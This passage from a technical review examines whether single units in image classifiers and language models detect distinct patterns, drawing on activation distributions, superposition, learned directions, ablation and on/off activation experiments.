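For these neurons in V4, responses between the two extremes varied roughly linearly with an image's similarity to the most and least activating images. That similarity explained 23% of the variation in predicted responses on average, compared with 4% when random images replaced the most and least activating ones. More than three quarters of the variation remains unexplained. Because the responses were graded, the finding gives no reason to expect a valley in the distribution between the two patterns. A plot could still show one if the images came mostly from the two extremes.

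This applies only partly to artificial units. A ReLU unit can signal two patterns this way only while its pre-activation stays above zero, so it needs a steady positive input to serve as the baseline firing. Unit 3b:379 lacks this input, since its pre-activation is usually negative. It is more like the other neurons in the same brain areas, which stay near their baseline for most images and respond strongly to a few.

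Units whose activation function can output negative values, such as tanh, don't need a baseline. *What is Missing?* points out that such a unit could represent a pattern with positive values and its absence with negative ones, or the other way round. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the language model, the sentiment unit reversed its sign, which shows that the choice can be arbitrary.

### Unrelated patterns in the upper peak

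Polysemantic units, such as the one in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, create a different problem. Suppose such a unit has two well-separated peaks on 1,000 images:

| Images | Number | In the upper peak |
|---|---|---|
| Cat faces | 100 | 95 |
| Car fronts | 100 | 95 |
| Everything else | 800 | 10 |

Nothing in the density plot distinguishes this unit from one that responds to a single pattern in 200 images. Labels don't reveal the problem either if someone tests only one of them:

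| Label | Recall | Precision | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 95% | 47.5% | 0.83 |
| Car front | 95% | 47.5% | 0.83 |
| Cat face or car front | 95% | 95% | 0.94 |

The informedness for "cat face" is about the same as for AlexNet's monarch unit. A test that only checks whether pictures of cats activate the unit would confirm the label. The low precision suggests that the label is incomplete, and a random sample of images from the upper peak would quickly show that the unit also responds to cars. Mu and Andreas allow formulas that join concepts with "or" to describe such units. In the image classifiers they studied, many units matched a coherent concept, while others detected several unrelated ones.

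A popular explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that a network represents more patterns than it has units by giving each pattern its own combination of units. For example, four units can represent six patterns if each pattern activates a different pair. Every unit then responds to three patterns, but the active pair shows which pattern is present. The code fails when patterns occur together, because different sets of patterns can activate the same units. All four units are active when the pattern for units 1 and 2 appears with the pattern for units 3 and 4, but also when the pattern for units 1 and 3 appears with the pattern for units 2 and 4. Superposition therefore works best for patterns rare enough that they seldom occur together, which is true of many objects in photographs.

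Superposition also makes negative weights harder to interpret. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of six numbers, which takes 12 hidden units to do exactly. Each input affected only its own output in networks with 12 units, but with ten or fewer, it also made positive and negative contributions to unrelated outputs, and the negative ones kept those outputs from becoming active. A dog's face might likewise inhibit a unit in an image classifier only to correct for overlap between feature representations, even if the absence of dogs is irrelevant to that unit's function.

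Hamblin and colleagues sampled 20 units in a deep layer of GoogLeNet and looked for the images with the largest positive and negative contributions to each. Some images, such as a dog's face, a bird and an emergency vehicle, were in the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 units. This fits superposition but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows which contributions are necessary for the units to function.

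### Labels for different levels of activation

A unit can respond more strongly to one pattern than to another. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes unit 136 in the last stage of a ResNet-50, whose highest activations come from snow and skiing and whose lower ones often come from dogs and similar animals. Someone who labelled this unit from its top images would miss the dogs. Unit 140 responds to birds throughout, but to different kinds of birds at different activation levels.

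The lower activations also matter to the network. Oikarinen and Weng set each unit in the ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how much this changed the accuracy and the loss on each image. They then worked out how much of a unit's total effect came from the images that activated it most:

| Most activating images | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
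| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2% has about eight times as much effect as an average one, but these images are so few that they account for very little of the total effect. Many labelling methods use even fewer images. The total includes harmful changes as well as helpful ones, so some of it may be noise rather than a useful contribution from the unit.

One response is to label each part of the activation range separately. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) use clustering to divide a unit's activations into ranges, then search for a logical formula for each range. For a unit like 136, this could give one formula for snow and another for dogs. Oikarinen and Weng object that five ranges with three concepts each produce 15 concepts per unit, combined in complicated ways.

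One method describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. If a unit's explanation is "3 × snow + 1 × dog", its predicted activation is three times the probability that the image contains snow plus the probability that it contains a dog. A model that compares images with text estimates these probabilities. The method uses at most ten concepts per unit and stops earlier if another one would add little. This formula predicts about 3 for snow, 1 for dogs and 0 for most other images. If the actual activations scatter only a little around these predictions, their distribution could have three peaks. With more scatter, the dog peak would merge with the one near 0.

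Oikarinen and Weng tested explanations by predicting activations on new images, using a second model of the same kind. For units in the last stage of the ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.12 for labels from Network Dissection, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.38 for weighted sums. A correlation of 0.38 means the explanation accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation. They also replaced a unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how close the network's outputs stayed to normal. On a scale where using the unit's average activation for every image scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, the weighted sums scored 0.07.

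The model and the list of concepts may both contribute to this difficulty, but Oikarinen and Weng think much of it arises because many units have no simple explanation. *What is Missing?* notes that their method also can't distinguish images that inhibit a unit from images that leave it unaffected, because it uses activations after ReLU.

### Single units and learned directions

If patterns are spread over several units, it may be better to study directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of a layer's units. A direction gives one number per image, as a unit does, so one can plot its activation distribution the same way. Choosing the weights is difficult because a layer has infinitely many directions.

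In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) clustered images by the activations they produced in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs, and took the centre of each cluster as a direction. They scored each direction by the similarity of the five images that activated it most, as measured by another image network. The cluster directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units and directions from several other methods.

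Some of this advantage may have little to do with what the network learned. Clustering groups images that already have similar activations in the layer, so the top images for a cluster should resemble one another. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between clusters and units in untrained networks. The gap is therefore weak evidence that training produces superposition, although the directions could still help describe what the layer responds to.

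*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes unit 3b:359 in GoogLeNet, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. A sparse autoencoder split it mainly into three directions, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. The paper's author suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on the total activation of the directions. As the penalty rose, the activations of the double-curve direction shrank and those of the two single-curve directions grew. This supports the view that the unit combines two separate patterns, but it also means that the directions found depend on the penalty the researcher chooses. The author offers such cases as examples and doesn't claim to have tested them systematically.

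Human judgements provide a more direct comparison. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 people for three experiments. Each person saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction, nine contrasting images, and two new images, then chose the new image that matched the strongly activating set. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

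In the first experiment, the contrasting images were those with the lowest activations. Colin and colleagues noticed that people could sometimes pick the right image by elimination. If all the contrasting images show monkeys, for example, the new image without a monkey is probably right, whatever the unit responds to. In the other two experiments, they chose contrasting images from the same categories as the strongly activating images or from related categories.

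| Experiment | Network | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| 2, matched categories | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| 3, matched categories | VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Learned directions did better every time, and in both networks people understood them better in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was easier to understand than VGG-16 when people saw directions, but there was no significant difference when they saw units. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 has more superposition, because its directions spread over more units.

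The way Colin and colleagues chose the directions probably made them easier to understand. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most, found ten directions that together approximated the layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. If a unit responds to cats and cars, this could keep a cat direction and drop the cars. The direction would then be easier to understand than the unit, but would describe only part of what the unit does. They checked that the directions affected the network's answers at least as much as the units did, so the directions weren't irrelevant patterns.

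### The case for single units

The same experiments also suggest that people can interpret single units fairly well. People chose correctly more than three quarters of the time, even when the categories were matched. Accuracy for ResNet-50's units fell by less than three percentage points between the first two experiments, so elimination explains little of people's success. Few of AlexNet's conv5 units had passed Gale and colleagues' test, but that test was much stricter because it required people to see an object in generated images rather than match photographs.

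Zimmermann and colleagues' figure of about 80% comes from the largest study of this kind, with more than 1,900 participants and 767 units from nine networks. The figure is for people who saw photographs as examples. Generated images helped less in every network where the researchers tried them. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to understand, and units in ConvNeXt and a vision transformer were harder to understand than those in GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. According to Colin and colleagues, a later automated version of the test found that networks differ mainly in how many units are very hard to understand.

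There is also a structural reason to take units seriously, which is that a convolutional network applies ReLU to each unit separately. This distinguishes a unit's own axis from an arbitrary direction, and it fits Bau and colleagues' finding that random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves. Similarly, Klindt and colleagues found that adding two units together usually gave a less coherent set of top images than the better unit gave alone, though some pairs gave a more coherent one. Single units therefore seem easier to interpret than most directions but harder than the best ones.

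People understand units best at the extremes, which is the main limit on this case. Units that people understood well in Zimmermann and colleagues' easy test did not reliably stay easy when the two new images came from less extreme activations. The researchers considered whether this harder test was unfair, because if a unit had a small separate peak at high activations, the example images could come from that peak and the new images from another, with a different pattern in each. They dismissed this worry because the activations they plotted had a single peak. But unit 136 responds to snow at high activations and dogs at lower ones, and a unit can change patterns in this way without a dip in the distribution between them. The number of peaks is therefore poor evidence both for whether a unit detects a single pattern and for whether its high and low activations stand for "present" and "absent".

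## Whether the network uses the difference between the two peaks

Even if a unit's two peaks perfectly match the presence and absence of wheels, the network could tell cars from boats without using that unit. Experiments on premise 5 can show whether the unit affects the network's answers, and whether the effect depends only on which peak an activation falls in or also on its exact value. Researchers have studied the first question extensively but the second very little.

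### Removing units from a trained network

In an ablation experiment, researchers usually fix a unit's output at zero for every image, leave the rest of the network unchanged and measure the loss in accuracy. Morcos and colleagues did this for a fully connected network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compared each unit's CCMAS, their index of class selectivity, with the accuracy the network lost without that unit.

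The networks do not seem to rely mainly on selective units, because removing those units did not do the most damage. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in the MNIST network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. The early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the others.

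Removing a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes, however, even when overall accuracy barely changes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took an AlexNet trained on Places and removed a conv5 unit that responds to beds. Accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so these results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. Removing more selective units tended to reduce accuracy more on the worst-affected class but less overall.

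For more than half of the conv5 units, removing just that unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class. Some drop is expected by chance, because the figure is for the worst of 365 classes. If removing a unit made 4% of answers switch between right and wrong at random, the worst class would typically lose about 4 points with 200 test images per class, as in Places. A loss of 10 points is therefore probably not due to chance. Under the same assumption, the worst class in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50 test images per class, would lose about 9 points by chance.

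Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of their scene-trained VGG-16. For the class "ski resort", they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much damage each one's removal did on the training images, then measured accuracy on other images:

| Units in the layer | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
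| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results were similar for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Units important to many classes also matched nameable concepts better than units important to one class or none.

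This experiment is strong evidence that the classifier uses units that respond to meaningful patterns. But Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage removing them caused, not by the shape of their activation distributions, so the experiment doesn't show whether units with two peaks matter more than others.

Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, changed the activation of each of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, one at a time. They used an image generator to turn the changed activations into a new picture, rather than passing them directly to the output layer, then ran that picture through the classifier and recorded how the probability of the original class changed. Some units changed the probability for a dog breed by more than 0.15 on average, and a few did so for several breeds, but no single unit had this much effect on Border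 collies.

The generator makes these results hard to compare with ablation. Changing one unit may give the dog in the new picture a longer snout, which affects many other units when the classifier processes the picture. The change in probability therefore includes the effects of all those units.

### Backup by other units

A network may have several units that do the same job. Suppose two units both output 10 for images with a wheel and 0 for others, and the network labels an image "car" when their sum is above 5 and "boat" otherwise. Removing either unit changes no labels, but removing both makes the network label every car "boat". A researcher who removed one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use wheels.

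In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) tested fully connected networks trained on small images. They ranked the units by selectivity, among other measures, and removed more and more of them from the top or bottom of the ranking. When they ranked all the layers together, selectivity was a poor guide to importance, as Morcos and colleagues had found. But within a single layer of a ReLU network, removing the more selective units harmed classification more.

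Both results can be true because layers differ in their typical selectivity and in how much the network depends on them. If early layers have low selectivity but are very important, selective units can seem unimportant across the whole network even if they matter most within each layer. This doesn't fully explain the earlier results, since Morcos and colleagues also found no positive relationship between selectivity and importance within the layers of their convolutional networks. They removed units one at a time for that comparison, so some of the difference may be due to other units compensating for the one removed.

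Zhou and colleagues also found that removing the five most important conv5 units for a scene class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units are important for most classes, some for only a few and some for none.

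### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation tests a network that has learned to work with all its units, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded class selectivity, averaged over the units of each layer and then over the layers. These are the results of penalising it:

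| Network and images | Mean selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 2.5 | no change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 20 | fell by about 2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | divided by 10 | fell by about 1 point |

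Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. With the strongest reward, the accuracy of the ResNet-18 fell to about 25%.

The networks might have kept the same selectivity in combinations of units, where the penalty didn't apply. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. The penalty lowered this maximum, but it had little effect in the last two convolutional layers. Class information may therefore have remained available in combinations of units close to the output.

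These experiments show that a network can classify well without highly class-selective units, but not that it can classify well without pattern detectors, because the index measures selectivity for a single class. A unit that outputs 1 for every image in 100 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes and 0 for all other images has two perfectly separated peaks, but its class selectivity is only 0.34, slightly below the normal average in the ResNet-18. The results for beds and ski resorts suggest that ordinary networks do use the selective units they learn, and the experiments with less selective networks don't show otherwise.

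### A direct test of the two peaks

To test whether a network uses only which peak a unit's activation belongs to, a researcher can replace each activation with the mean of its peak. This keeps the difference between the peaks but removes all differences within them. The rest of the network stays the same, so the loss in accuracy shows how much the exact values mattered. The reverse test moves each activation to the other peak by adding or subtracting the distance between the two means, so the activation stays the same distance above or below its peak's mean.

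Suppose the wheel unit's peaks have means of 2 and 10, and its output weight is 0.5. The network adds 0.5 times the activation to the contribution of all other units, and answers "car" if the total is positive and "boat" if it is negative. Four images might give these totals:

| Image | Activation | Other units | Original total | With the peak's mean | Moved to the other peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
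| Car 1 | 12 | −4 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Car 2 | 8 | −3 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Boat 1 | 3 | −2.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Boat 2 | 1 | −3 | −2.5 | −2 | 1.5 |

Replacing each activation with the mean of its peak changes none of the four answers, while moving it to the other peak changes all of them. For these images, the network uses the difference between the peaks and doesn't need the exact values. The exact value would matter for car 1 if the other units contributed −5.5, because replacing 12 with 10 would then lower the total from 0.5 to −0.5 and make the answer wrong. If the output weight were 0.01 instead of 0.5, moving an activation to the other peak would change the total by only 0.08, so neither test would be likely to change an answer.

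When the peaks are well separated, moving an activation to the other peak nearly always changes the total more than replacing it with its own peak's mean, because the peaks are further apart than the values within them. How much each change reduces accuracy is therefore more informative than which change reduces it more. Single-peaked units are a helpful comparison. Splitting a normal distribution at its median and replacing each half with its mean preserves 64% of the variance, compared with about 81% for two equal normal peaks four standard deviations apart. If this replacement reduces accuracy just as little for single-peaked units, the result for a two-peaked unit provides little evidence about its peaks.

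Changing one unit may have no effect because others respond to the same pattern, so the researcher should also change groups of similar units together and measure accuracy for each class. Moving activations across the gap also produces combinations that the network never encountered in training, such as low activation in the wheel unit with high activation in the units for tyres and hubcaps. Some of the drop in accuracy could come from this mismatch.

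Ablation has a similar problem. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their mean activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. The mean of a unit with two distant peaks often lies in the valley between them, where the unit's activation almost never falls, while zero is a common value for most ReLU units. This may partly explain the extra damage, but Morcos and colleagues didn't test whether it came from units with two peaks.

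If a unit's lower peak is at zero, ablation does about half of what the reverse test does. It moves every activation in the upper peak to the lower one and leaves the lower peak almost unchanged. The large losses for single classes therefore suggest that the difference between high and low activations matters. But ablation also removes all the differences within the upper peak, so it can't show whether the exact values matter too.

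A non-exhaustive search found no studies that replaced each activation in an image classifier with the mean of its peak. The closest experiments turn whole layers on or off at a threshold of zero.

### On/off activations in image classifiers

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, recorded the activations of an AlexNet and replaced every positive value with 1, leaving the zeros as they were. They then trained a new linear classifier on these values to recognise 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL photographs. The scores are mean average precision, which summarises precision at all levels of recall and averages the result over the classes:

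| Layer | Original activations | On/off activations |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 25.1% | 17.7% |
| conv2 | 45.3% | 43.0% |
| conv5 | 65.6% | 60.8% |
| fc6 | 71.7% | 71.5% |
| fc7 | 74.1% | 73.7% |

The exact values added almost nothing to the on/off values in the fully connected layers and a moderate amount in conv5. This shows how much information the on/off values contain. It doesn't show whether AlexNet's own later layers could work with them, because the new classifier could learn weights suited to on/off values.

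Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, came closer to the direct test by leaving the trained network unchanged. They replaced all the positive activations in one layer with a single constant, chosen to match the overall size of the layer's activations, and passed the result to the next layer. In small convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed close to normal when they did this in the last convolutional layer but fell more when they did it in the middle layers. A VGG-16 trained on ImageNet also kept much of its accuracy when they did this in the last layer, while the results for earlier layers varied.

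Using one constant for the whole layer distorts the activations more than using each unit's own mean. If one unit's positive activations average 40 and another's average 2, both might become 10. The next layer's weights are adapted to the original sizes, so some of the lost accuracy probably comes from this mismatch rather than from the loss of exact values. The threshold is also fixed at zero, so for a unit like 3b:379, whose positive activations have no second peak, the method treats a faint response to noise the same as a strong response to a curve. If a unit's valley is well above zero, the method puts both peaks in the "on" group.

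Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, make a broader claim based on experiments with MNIST and CIFAR-10. They treat each ReLU as a gate that is open when its pre-activation is positive and closed otherwise, and conclude that the gates store almost all the information the network learns. The exact values that pass through the open gates still affect the class scores, because the network's output is a linear function of the image for any fixed set of open gates.

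A layer of on/off units can also represent a quantity that comes in degrees. Suppose ten units respond to curvature, and the first turns on at a curvature of 1, the second at 2 and so on up to 10. The number of active units then gives the curvature to within about one step. Good accuracy with on/off activations therefore doesn't show that the patterns the units detect are simply present or absent, or that any unit's activation distribution had two peaks.

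### On/off features and routing in language models

Two recent studies test on/off representations more directly, but in language models, so they are only indirect evidence about image classifiers. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders and similar networks on the activations of small language models. Some versions allowed each learned feature to have any positive activation, while others restricted it to 0 or 1.

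Another language model tested how interpretable the features were by writing a description of each one and using it to predict which passages would activate the feature. When every feature counted equally, the on/off features scored at least as well as the ordinary ones. But they reconstructed the original activity less accurately, and putting their reconstructions back into the original language model made its predictions worse, so the exact values carried information that the on/off features lost.

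The gain in interpretability also disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they were active. In one layer, the most frequent on/off feature was active for over half of all tokens (words or parts of words), while no ordinary feature was active for more than 10%. The most frequent on/off features were hard to interpret. Quirke and colleagues suspect these features contain information that weak activations would otherwise carry. If so, forcing activations into two states can move the ambiguity to other features instead of removing it.

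Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, studied the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small, which process each token separately. In the last of these layers, seven units are active for most tokens. Another unit, 2123, is active for 94.7% of tokens when none of the seven are active, but for only 0.5% when all of them are. Removing the layer's output also harmed prediction more when none of the seven were active, raising perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 43.3%, compared with 10.1% when all seven were active.

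Balogh then used eight of the layer's units to try to predict which quarter of the tokens needed the most nonlinear processing. On/off values gave an accuracy of 79.2% and exact values 78.8%, neither much better than the roughly 75% that always answering "no" would give. Exact values were clearly more useful for predicting the size of the layer's output, explaining 36% of the variation compared with 22% for on/off values.

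Balogh also set unit 2123 to zero, which changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. Forcing it on for tokens where all seven other units were active had no measurable effect. The unit's state is still a good sign of when the layer matters, so Balogh concludes that the unit is an indicator and not a cause, although the layer's other 3,071 units could have compensated for the changes. The clean arrangement around unit 2123 did not appear in the larger models GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large.
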